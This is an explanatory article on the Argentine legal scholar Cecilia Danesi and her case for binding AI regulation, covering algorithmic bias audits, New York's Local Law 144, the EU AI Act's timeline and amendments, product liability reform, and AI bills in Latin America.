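# Cecilia Danesi on AI Regulation in Argentina and Latin America

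## Who is Cecilia Danesi, and what is her case for regulating AI?

Cecilia Celeste Danesi is an Argentine legal scholar who writes about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do to people, who should be held responsible for it, and which laws could prevent it. She teaches at the Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA) in Spain and advises parliamentarians and international bodies on digital policy. She mainly argues that ethical principles for AI do little unless courts and regulators can enforce them. She also wants independent teams to examine the systems that can do the most harm, whether or not the companies behind them agree.

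Much of this work concerns Latin America. Danesi wrote a chapter for *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a volume from the Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA), an intergovernmental body. In it, she warned that many countries in the region lack adequate rules for AI and enough specialists. They therefore risk importing technology whose local effects they cannot judge.

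### From traffic accidents to algorithms

Danesi earned her law degree at the University of Buenos Aires and specialised in torts, the branch of private law that covers who pays when one person harms another. Her CV in UPSA's *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas*, the guide to a course she teaches in 2026–27, lists a book on traffic accidents and a master's degree in torts from the University of Girona, with a thesis on damage caused by autonomous vehicles. At Buenos Aires she taught civil obligations, torts, and AI and law, and coordinated IALAB, the university's AI laboratory.

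Self-driving cars connect her old subject with her new one. If a human driver hits a pedestrian, a court can ask whether the driver was careless, but if software was driving, the court has to consider the manufacturer, the programmers and the owner, who can each blame the others.

Her joint doctorate from Salamanca and Perugia addressed the same difficulty for products in general. In *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, Danesi examined Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 European law that makes producers liable for damage from defective products. Eugenio Llamas Pombo and Lorenzo Mezzasoma supervised the thesis. She has also won the Castán Tobeñas prize for private law, awarded by a Spanish legal academy in Aragon.

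Liability law helps people who know that somebody has harmed them and can trace how, such as a pedestrian hit by a car. But a job applicant whom a program ranked near the bottom usually knows only that nobody called. Danesi's work on bias is largely about people in the applicant's position, which may be why it relies heavily on checks before the harm and little on lawsuits after it.

UPSA's leaflet *Gobernanza ética de la inteligencia artificial*, dated June 2026, lists Danesi as professor and co-director of an online master's degree in the ethical governance of AI. The university also lists her as a member of UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI platform and of an expert group on parliaments and digital policy at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments. Women4Ethical AI supports governments and companies in giving women an equal part in the design and use of AI, according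 to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a survey by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Danesi's link with ParlAmericas, an organisation of the 35 national legislatures of the Americas, goes back to at least 15 June 2023, when it presented its Digital Caucus at an online meeting of more than 90 people from 19 countries. The caucus is a working group of legislators who develop proposals on digital governance. Danesi sat on the meeting's panel with a Chilean senator and a Uruguayan ambassador. The agenda, ParlAmericas' *Intercambio parlamentario virtual sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales* (2023), gives the panel's theme as inclusive governance of AI and the priorities for legislative work. The agenda and ParlAmericas' report of the meeting, *Virtual Parliamentary Exchange on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Rights* (2023), both introduce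 her as a researcher at UPSA, not as an adviser. A later biographical note calls her an adviser to the caucus, so she may have taken up that role after the launch.

That note accompanies Danesi's November 2025 essay, *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la 'algocracia'*. It is also the source for her least certain role, as a member of "the group of experts" of the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. The note does not name the group, which was probably neither of the two bodies of independent experts that help the Commission apply its AI law, because the Commission announced their appointment only on 1 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). UPSA describes her more loosely as a consultant to the Commission on digital transformation.

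### What she has written

Danesi reached a general audience with *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The Empire of Algorithms"), a 278-page book that the Buenos Aires publisher Galerna released in 2022. *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico* (Sáenz Leandro, 2024), a review in a Spanish journal of international affairs, describes it as a friendly introduction for people without technical training. Danesi explains algorithms and machine learning, then covers their environmental harm, bias, social networks and elections, and surveillance. An appendix surveys AI regulation in Latin America, Spain and Portugal. The reviewer liked the book but noted that it does not cover how people in Latin America resist or adapt these technologies in practice, or how the region's governments act as intermediaries for large technology companies. The second omission matters to her argument because Danesi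 would ask governments to police the same companies that sell them surveillance software.

Two of Danesi's texts from 2024 have narrower audiences. She and Mario Torres Jarrín, a colleague at UPSA, wrote a policy brief on algorithmic audits, which examine an automated system, its data and its effects to find bias and other harms and propose corrections. The brief, a short piece of advocacy for officials, asks governments to act. They wrote it for the network of research institutes that advises the G20 group of large economies, and the think tank Global Solutions Initiative lists it on its page *Cecilia Danesi* under Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency. In *Derechos del consumidor en la encrucijada de la inteligencia artificial*, a book for lawyers, Danesi (2024) returned to the subject of her doctorate and called in the subtitle for a "necessary reform" of the defective products directive.

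Her chapter for SELA, published in July 2025, grew out of a class for diplomats and public officials on the United Nations and AI. It mostly surveys what international organisations have done, then makes proposals for the region. Her November 2025 essay appeared in *Telos*, the magazine of the Telefónica foundation in Spain. It is four pages long and is the most compact and most heated statement of her position.

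In 2026 her public work has centred on teaching. She co-directed and moderated a summer school in Salamanca from 29 June to 3 July. The programme, UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), lists an opening session with the UNESCO co-chair of Women4Ethical AI and later talks by staff of Telefónica, Google and Huawei. The topics of her autumn course include designing an agency to supervise AI and carrying out an audit.

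These texts are legal analysis, advocacy and popular explanation. Danesi takes her facts about how particular systems behave largely from cases that other people uncovered. The short reading list under the *Telos* essay includes two well-known American books about such cases, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

### Algocracy

Danesi begins the essay with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of the social contract, who asked how people could live together by giving up part of their freedom in return for security, equality and collective rights. She thinks AI has upset that bargain. She writes that nobody elects algorithms, yet they shape people's lives at least as much as a parliament's decisions do. She calls this "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, in which real power lies in mathematical formulas that most people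 can neither notice nor decipher, and that work as the few who really hold that power intend.

That definition shifts between attributing power to the formulas and attributing it to a small number of people. The second reading is the useful one for a lawyer, because a court can fine a company but not a formula. Danesi seems to favor that reading too when she calls the concentration of this power in a few technology companies a democratic challenge of the first order.

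Danesi gives three examples of this power: deciding which news item a person sees first, which candidate deserves a job interview, and whom to put under surveillance. She says such decisions used to belong exclusively to political, economic or judicial actors. But the economic actors included newspaper editors, who ordered the news, and employers, who picked the candidates, and voters controlled neither. Only surveillance was mainly a public power, so the comparison with parliament fits that example best. For news and hiring, the stronger complaint is about scale and secrecy. A biased hiring program can affect every firm that buys it, whereas a prejudiced personnel manager affects only one, and applicants never see the program.

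In *El imperio de los algoritmos*, Danesi distinguishes between visible and invisible AI to make a point about secrecy. As Sáenz Leandro reports it, autonomous weapons are visible AI, while the systems that make automatic decisions on digital platforms are invisible. People readily argue about killer robots because they can picture them, but few argue about the program that orders their search results, although they encounter it every day. The line between the two has blurred since 2022, because people who talk to a chatbot know that it is AI but still cannot see why it gives one answer and not another. The underlying worry still applies, because people cannot contest a decision if they do not know that a machine played a part in it.

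Danesi argues that human rights took shape when most violations happened in the physical world, but that more of them now happen in the digital world, where they are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to detect. She mentions the rights to non-discrimination, to free expression and information, and to associate and strike. She concludes that lawmakers should reinterpret old rights for new conditions and prepare new ones, such as "neurorights", which would protect the privacy of a person's thoughts against technological manipulation.

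### Bias and high-risk systems

The danger of AI that Danesi discusses most often is algorithmic bias, a systematic disadvantage that an automated system imposes on a group of people, often because it learned the bias from past data or because its designers' choices built it in. She stresses that these systems can worsen existing bias as well as reproduce it. Suppose a company that has employed mostly men for twenty years gives a hiring program its old personnel records and uses it to find more people like its best staff. The program may score women lower even though nobody instructed it to. If the company follows its recommendations, next year's records will contain even fewer women, which will strengthen the program's bias toward men.

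Her other examples in the essay are facial recognition systems that make many more errors with Black people and search engines that perpetuate sexist stereotypes. She names no products and gives no error rates, so the examples explain the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

Danesi sorts the causes of bias using what she calls the "P.E.A. formula", from the Spanish words for programmer, training and learning. Sáenz Leandro counts it among the highlights of her 2022 book. The three words roughly correspond to three points at which prejudice can enter: when people decide what the program should look for, when it learns from a stock of data, and when it keeps adjusting to its users. On the third, Danesi says in the *Telos* essay that people train the algorithm every time they interact with an AI system. This fairly describes a social media feed that reacts to each click, but it is less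 accurate for a credit-scoring model that a bank updates only once a year.

Danesi wants compulsory audits for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose errors could seriously harm people's safety or rights. European Union legislation also gives the term a precise legal meaning. Danesi singles out justice, health, security and public administration as critical sectors. Hospital software that puts women too low in the queue for a doctor is an everyday example of a high-risk system. A music service that plays too few female singers is a less serious problem, and not every bias needs a law.

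Despite these criticisms, Danesi writes that algorithms should be "neither demonised nor idealised". She argues that bad design can deepen injustice, but that governing the same tools well can strengthen democracy and extend rights. Sáenz Leandro found the same balance in the 2022 book, where Danesi describes the energy used to train AI models and then discusses "green algorithms" that would reduce it. Some of her language is more pessimistic. In the essay, she calls the beauty standards on social media "diabolical" and the impact of AI on human rights "total".

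### Why good intentions are not enough

The last step in her case depends on the difference between binding law and soft law. Courts or regulators can enforce binding law but not soft law, such as official guidance or a recommendation. For example, a driver who breaks a speed limit can expect a fine, but one who ignores a transport ministry's advice to rest every two hours breaks no rule.

Most ethical principles for AI are voluntary. A company can endorse fairness and transparency, sell a hiring program that fails on both, and face no penalty beyond bad publicity. A rejected applicant cannot enforce a statement of values in court. Danesi therefore insists that governing AI requires binding rules, not just declarations of good intentions, to balance the power of platforms against the rights of citizens. In her chapter for SELA, she adds that ethics must be neither an abstract aspiration nor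 a marketing strategy.

In the same chapter, Danesi still asks technology companies for ethical commitments that go beyond what the law demands, and she wants accountability to be both a legal requirement and a normal business practice. She calls the whole programme "ethical governance of AI" and uses the term for a combination of binding rules, supervision, expert advice, planning and education, not just a voluntary code. The political idea behind the programme is the "digital social contract" of her *Telos* essay, a collective agreement on the limits of AI and on the duties of states, companies and citizens.

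Danesi uses two existing texts as guides. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties according to how risky a system's use is and adds rules for general-purpose models. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding text that its member states adopted in November 2021. By her own test, only the AI Act can restrain an unwilling company.

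## What does Danesi think an AI law should require?

Danesi's proposals follow from how she thinks bias arises. Her "P.E.A. formula" names three sources, the programmer, the training and the learning, and each can produce bias without anyone wishing women or minorities harm. A law that punished only deliberate discrimination would therefore not cover most of what worries her.

Sáenz Leandro describes the formula as an intuitive teaching device, and it can be applied to real cases. In their 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, that year's edition of the G20's research network, Danesi and Torres Jarrín mention an Amazon hiring system that favoured men, a Google Photos program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a Bloomberg study of more than 5,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which found extreme racial and gender bias. The hiring case fits under training if the program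 learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. The photo case may also fit there, if the program had seen too few Black faces, but it could instead belong under programmer, because somebody decided what to test before release. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two faults, although the first calls for better data and the second for better testing. A system can also pick up bias from its users, so a program that passes an inspection may fail the same inspection months later.

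Danesi and Torres Jarrín argue that people cannot detect such bias unaided because AI is everywhere and almost imperceptible. They complain that companies have no duty to tell people when AI is influencing them, or to explain how their algorithms work. They want disclosure first, especially of a system's objectives and variables, so that someone can then examine the system. But disclosure would not be enough for a woman rejected by a hiring program. Even a full explanation of her own score would not tell her whether women in general do worse than men. Someone has to compare everybody's results, which is probably the best reason for audits.

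### The four commitments

Danesi says the digital social contract should include at least four commitments. The first is compulsory audits of high-risk systems, which she compares to outside reviews of companies' accounts. She wants the independent audit teams to come from several disciplines, because their work would be social and legal as well as technical. The second is public transparency about the use of AI in institutions and essential services. The third is human responsibility, meaning that no significant decision should rest on an algorithm alone. The fourth is diversity, with people representing different genders, cultures and social contexts taking part in both design and oversight.

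A legislator would still have to decide what these aims cover. The brief defines high-risk systems as those that could cause "a huge harm in people's lives", for example by discriminating. But a regulator often cannot know whether a system discriminates until someone has audited it. Aránguiz Villagrán (2022) offers a more usable test in *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, a guide for Latin American officials that the brief cites. His test has four questions, and an official can at least estimate the answers to most of them in advance: how important the system's task is, how often the system is likely to be wrong, how badly an error would hurt someone, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups.

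Alongside the audits, the brief proposes measures that each government would take at home. A committee of experts from several disciplines would advise the public sector and issue guides to good practice. A national plan would set out the government's priorities and main steps. Schools, universities and vocational courses would teach people about disruptive technologies. Of the domestic measures, only the mandatory supervision of high-risk algorithms would directly bind companies. The committee's guides would be soft law, which the brief calls "a dead letter" when a country has nothing else. They could still help a supervisor decide what a competent audit looks like.

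The neurorights that Danesi supports would protect the integrity of people's "cognitive identity" and the privacy of their thoughts. She says that the existence of these rights proves that legislation must evolve. That argument is weak, because people can propose a right that nobody needs or that older rights already cover. She also doesn't say which technologies would violate these rights or what duties the rights would impose on whom. A headset that records brain activity is an obvious candidate for a violation. It is much less clear whether a program that guesses an applicant's personality from a video interview invades the privacy of thought or just draws a bad conclusion from the applicant's face.

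### A worked example

In an invented example, a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for a management course, 600 from men and 400 from women. A program shortlists 60 of the men (10%) and 20 of the women (5%).

A technical audit would start by dividing the women's rate by the men's, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. The program would have had to shortlist 32 women to reach 0.8, and 40 to match the men's rate. If men and women were equally likely to be shortlisted, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

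The auditors would then look for the cause. They could give the program pairs of CVs that differ in a single detail and see which details lower the score. Suppose they find that the program marks down anyone who has spent more than a year out of work, because few of the chain's past managers had done so. They could remove that penalty, run the 1,000 applications again and count the women selected.

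Danesi doesn't say what the social and legal parts would contain, but the example suggests some of it. In the social part, auditors might find that most of the women with gaps had been looking after children or parents, and that past employees with similar gaps had managed shops well. The legal part would cover whether the job justifies the penalty, which an impact ratio cannot show, and whether the chain or its software supplier is responsible. Some professional auditors already go beyond the ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds governance and risk assessment to the statistical test, on the grounds that purely mathematical views of bias miss some of the harm.

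With public transparency, the applicants would learn that a program had ranked them, and perhaps that it had favoured men. However, Danesi limits this commitment to institutions and essential services. A public hospital that used the program would clearly have to disclose it, but a supermarket might not. The complaint in the brief about undisclosed AI is broader, so she may well want a wider duty to disclose than she wrote down.

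If the law required human responsibility, a recruiter would be in charge of the shortlist. But if the recruiter read only the 80 applications that the program selected, the program alone would have rejected 380 women and 540 men. Reading those 920 applications for five minutes each would take about 77 hours, which would remove much of the reason for buying the program. A less time-consuming rule would have the recruiter read a random sample of the rejections and any that an applicant challenges.

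Diverse participation could help earlier than the other commitments. Before the chain bought the program, someone who had taken three years off to raise a child might have asked how it treated people with gaps in their work history. But nobody can count on that, and without the data, a diverse team could miss the problem as easily as a uniform one.

### What happened in New York

The brief cites New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Danesi and Torres Jarrín say the audits are there "to detect and prevent" bias, but the law is better designed to detect it, because it sets no minimum impact ratio. The invented supermarket could publish its impact ratio of 0.5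 and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144, although it would risk a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned toward professional jobs because it came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates.

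The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of humans. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' letters said the law didn't apply to them. The results that employers did publish looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining makes financial sense because a discrimination case built on the employer's own published figures could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

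In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the published audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone, so the invented supermarket is worse than any result employers had published on sex alone. Some of the data was close to worthless. In at least one audit, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

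Missing information was more common than fake information, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If another 100 people had applied to the supermarket without stating their sex, the women's selection rate could have been anywhere from 4% (20 out of 500) to 24% (120 out of 500), and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The share was still 28% under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

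The city did little about this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting. DCI sells the audits the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

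New York City's experience with its own software is relevant to Danesi's second commitment. City agencies publish a yearly list of the algorithmic tools they use, and the March 2026 list was the longest so far. But City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on agencies to declare these tools themselves, so an agency can leave out a program that it doesn't recognise as AI or would rather not mention.

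Danesi could answer most of this well. New York required employers to publish a few ratios on a web page, whereas she wants a broader examination by independent experts, backed by mandatory supervision. Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes that would bring the law closer to her position. Employers would register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency would keep all audits in one public place and visibly punish employers who have none. The low numbers also support her view that rules accomplish little without enforcement, which proved true in New York even of a binding law. She has not made this argument herself. The brief presents the New York law as a model without discussing its gaps, and her November 2025 essay mentions neither study, though both had already appeared.

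### Who audits, and what can they see?

Even a well-enforced law has to specify who chooses and pays the auditor. In New York the employer does both, and the auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report bad results. Accounting, which Danesi uses as a comparison, has the same problem, because companies normally pay their financial auditors too. Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing auditors and stopping companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Neither the brief nor the essay specifies who should appoint or pay Danesi's independent teams.

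Access may be harder to arrange than independence. Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the code or the training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Aránguiz Villagrán defines a "third-party audit" as one in which an outsider judges a system only by its results. Under his definitions, only suppliers, clients or contractors of the audited institution can examine the system's inner workings, so the most independent auditors have the least access. He advises public bodies to write audit rights, technical documentation and access to the source code into the contract before they buy. For private systems, Gerchick and colleagues suggest a compromise that would let auditors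 run any test they liked through a remote connection without seeing the company's secrets. The supermarket's auditors would need at least that much access to find the penalty for career gaps. Danesi and Torres Jarrín want companies to be open about how their algorithms work, but they do not specify what an auditor may see.

Danesi's texts don't set a standard for passing the audit either. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, found problems with New York's impact ratios, its coverage of different groups and the reliability of the data. A broader audit would catch more but be harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can recalculate a ratio of 0.5, while two competent teams might disagree about the social effect of the same program. Aránguiz Villagrán prefers plain verdicts of compliant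 or non-compliant, which would suit the technical part of Danesi's audit much better than the social part. Danesi's texts also don't say whether a company must stop using a system that fails, or only consider the corrections the auditors propose.

### Does the human reviewer change anything?

New York's law shows how Danesi's first and third commitments could conflict. The law covers only tools that carry great weight in the decision, so an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. Human involvement then becomes a reason not to audit the tool. Danesi could prevent this by requiring audits of every high-risk system, regardless of who makes the final decision, and her wording seems to allow that.

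The law does not generally oblige employers to offer a human alternative, and neither of the two studies measured whether recruiters corrected the software's mistakes. A supervisor could test this by comparing recruiters' choices on a sample of applications with and without the scores. If the supermarket's recruiters picked 35 women unaided but only 20 once they had seen the ranking, the human check would be correcting very little. Danesi doesn't say how much time, information or authority the responsible person must have, so a recruiter who glanced at the list and signed it might satisfy the commitment as she words it.

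## Why does she take the EU AI Act and the UNESCO Recommendation as guides?

Danesi seldom drafts detailed rules herself. She prefers to point to texts that governments have already negotiated, and the 2024 brief gives her reasons.

She and Torres Jarrín begin with algorithmic bias, which they regard as a direct violation of human rights. Most governments have responded only with ethical principles, which Danesi and Torres Jarrín consider ineffective without the force of law. They therefore call for a "coercive ethical framework" and look for places that have started to build one. They mention New York City's hiring law and Spain's agency for supervising AI, but focus on the EU AI Act, which they regard as the first law in the world to regulate AI comprehensively and preventively.

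A comprehensive law covers hiring, health care and courts together, so legislators do not have to wait for a scandal in each field before regulating it. A preventive law puts duties on companies before anyone is hurt, which helps a job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her.

The argument shows that a country needs some binding law, but not that it needs this one. A government could instead enforce existing discrimination, consumer and data protection laws against companies that use AI, an option the brief doesn't discuss. Danesi had few models to choose from when she was writing her doctoral thesis, which described the legislative landscape as desolate and the EU as the pioneer.

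### What the AI Act requires, and when

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's web page *AI Act* illustrates with examples. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or scoring borrowers, are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no requirements for most other software.

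Danesi and Torres Jarrín single out Article 10, which requires the supplier of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The supplier must try to prevent and correct any it finds. The examination has to cover feedback loops, as when a hiring program shapes the personnel records it will learn from next year. Article 10 therefore deals with at least two of the sources of bias in Danesi's formula, training and learning.

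However, the supplier examines its own product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that outside assessment bodies currently deal with only one use on the Act's high-risk list, biometric systems. Hiring software is also on that list but needs no outside check. New York's law has the opposite gap, since it requires an independent auditor but doesn't require anyone to correct the problems the audit finds. Danesi seems to have in mind a compulsory independent audit with consequences, which neither law contains.

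Testing for bias against an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and European privacy law restricts such data. The amendments let more companies use it to look for bias, including those that only deploy a system, provided that no other data would do. The companies must delete the data afterwards and keep other parties from getting access to it. The limit on access could obstruct Danesi's independent teams, unless courts accept that a hired auditor is acting for the company.

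The brief also relies on the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before an organisation starts using a high-risk system, it must describe how it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm could follow, how people will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. Danesi and Torres Jarrín present this as a general obligation, but it mainly binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A public hospital would therefore have to do the assessment, but the supermarket in the invented example would not, even though its program is high-risk.

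The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most applications that a model's maker builds on its own model. The July amendments extended its powers to applications that another company in the same corporate group builds on the model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, so they would usually oversee a hiring program from a small independent supplier.

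In December 2026, neither Article 10 nor Article 27 applies yet.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including Articles 10 and 27 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
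| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including Article 10 | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Even after these dates, a supplier that put a hiring program on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

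The European Union blames the postponement on late technical standards and on member states being slow to set up their authorities. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no agreed standard for how thorough a bias examination must be.

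Critics disagree about whether the amendments to the AI Act went too far. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objects in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that they roll back protections for fundamental rights. Raposo's description is more accurate on bias, because Article 10 keeps its main duty, which now applies sixteen months later. The center has a better case on education, one of Danesi's priorities, because companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI and now only have to take measures to support such learning.

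### What non-binding texts can do

The brief names two further guides, the UNESCO Recommendation and the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Neither text is legally binding, but legislators can turn such texts into law, so Danesi can recommend them even though she dismisses principles without legal force.

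The OECD and UNESCO texts give governments a common vocabulary and often guide national rules, according to *The Rise of AI Authorities* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026). For example, the OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act adopts nearly the same definition, which determines what the Act covers. Brazil's and Chile's bills have a similar one, according to *AI Regulation in Latin America*, a comparison of bills in six countries by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Some of the bills compared also cite the OECD and UNESCO texts by name.

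UNESCO's text has the wider reach, because all 193 states that were then members adopted it. Under the Recommendation, states should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, keep humans responsible for them, offer redress to people the systems harm, and not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also has chapters on gender equality and the environment, two of Danesi's subjects. A legislator in a country with no AI law can point out that the government has already accepted all this. Danesi and Torres Jarrín want to go further and have an international conference draft a treaty on disruptive technologies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

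UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment, in which a national team collects statistics and consults experts on five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The resulting report recommends what the government should do next, though the government can publish it and then ignore it. The assessment can show whether a country has enough specialists to supervise AI systems, but it can't reveal a biased hiring program because it doesn't test individual systems. Chile completed the assessment before it revised its national AI policy and sent a bill to Congress in May 2024.

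### Compensation after the harm

Danesi also used European law as her starting point for compensation. Under the 1985 directive on defective products, an injured consumer has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Danesi thinks this worked well for decades, until digital technology called the directive's basic concepts into question. It was unclear whether software on its own counted as a product. The directive also focused on when a product went on sale, but an AI system can change afterwards through updates or its own learning. Consumers may also find it hard to prove a defect in a system that nobody can explain, or that nobody is legally required to explain.

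In 2022 the European Commission proposed a revision to ease the burden of proof in complex cases and ensure that consumers who buy from outside the EU always have a company inside it to hold liable. Danesi had called for reform, but in her thesis she describes human rights and algorithmic bias as the proposal's "grandes ausentes" (great absentees). She analyses bias as a product defect, alongside security flaws that let hackers in.

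On 9 December 2026, the revised directive replaces the old one and covers products that reach the market after that date, according to Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI*. Pérez García's *La responsabilidad por los daños causados por productos defectuosos* (2025) lists the main changes. Intangible goods and some digital services now count as products, and more businesses can be liable, including some online platforms. Consumers can claim for new types of damage, including medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

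These changes address most of Danesi's technical complaints but not the one about bias. According to the directive's preamble, discrimination should not by itself trigger liability. The new rules will make it easier for a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car to bring a claim, but a woman marked down by a hiring program will still have to rely on discrimination law. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which Danesi discusses in her thesis, but withdrew it in 2025. A Latin American law copied from the new product rules would therefore have the same gap on bias that she criticised.

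The position of chatbots is less clear. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* describes American lawsuits that blame the design of chatbots for addiction, depression and suicide, and predicts that similar cases will reach European courts.

### Does the European model fit Latin America?

Legislators in the region have borrowed from the EU AI Act. All the bills that the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed classify AI by risk, and most ban some uses. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports for the International Bar Association that under a 2023 Peruvian law, AI for hiring and firing counts as high-risk and requires human oversight and record-keeping. El Salvador passed an AI law in 2025.

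Brazil's bill is one of the most detailed. Companies would assess the risk of every system before selling or using it, and those deploying high-risk systems would also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. In some regulated sectors, the authority could require an external auditor to verify this assessment, which is closer to Danesi's position than the AI Act's treatment of hiring software is. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and have a human review it. The bill makes an exception when the review would take disproportionate effort, which could apply often where a program rejects hundreds of applicants.

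Chile's bill would require companies to manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout its life. An advisory council would identify high-risk uses, and a data protection authority, which did not yet exist when the think tank made its comparison, would enforce the rules. Brazil would give the coordinating role to its existing data protection authority, which would work with the regulators of each sector. Saverino and colleagues think the region's central dilemma is whether to extend the mandate of a data protection authority or build a specialised agency. Danesi's approving mention of Spain suggests that she leans toward a specialised agency, although the brief doesn't argue for one.

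Both bills have moved slowly. Brazil's Senate approved its version in December 2024 and sent it to the lower chamber. Writing in *AI Governance in Latin America* in 2025, Pomares expected the chamber to review it that year and thought Chile's bill could become law by year's end. In June 2026, Deslandes still described Chile's as a bill before Congress and Brazil's as draft legislation.

Sceptics doubt that the region's regulators could enforce such laws. At a 2025 conference of privacy professionals, the Chilean lawyer Javeria Sepulveda warned that heavy obligations could shut companies out if imposed before institutions were ready (Andrews, 2025, *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say*). She added that people who already fear state surveillance may not welcome a government that promises to monitor AI. Pomares argues that countries cannot transplant the European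 approach without the EU's "institutional density". The EU's own delays strengthen this objection, because if some of the world's richest countries could not get their authorities ready in two years, poorer ones will probably need longer.

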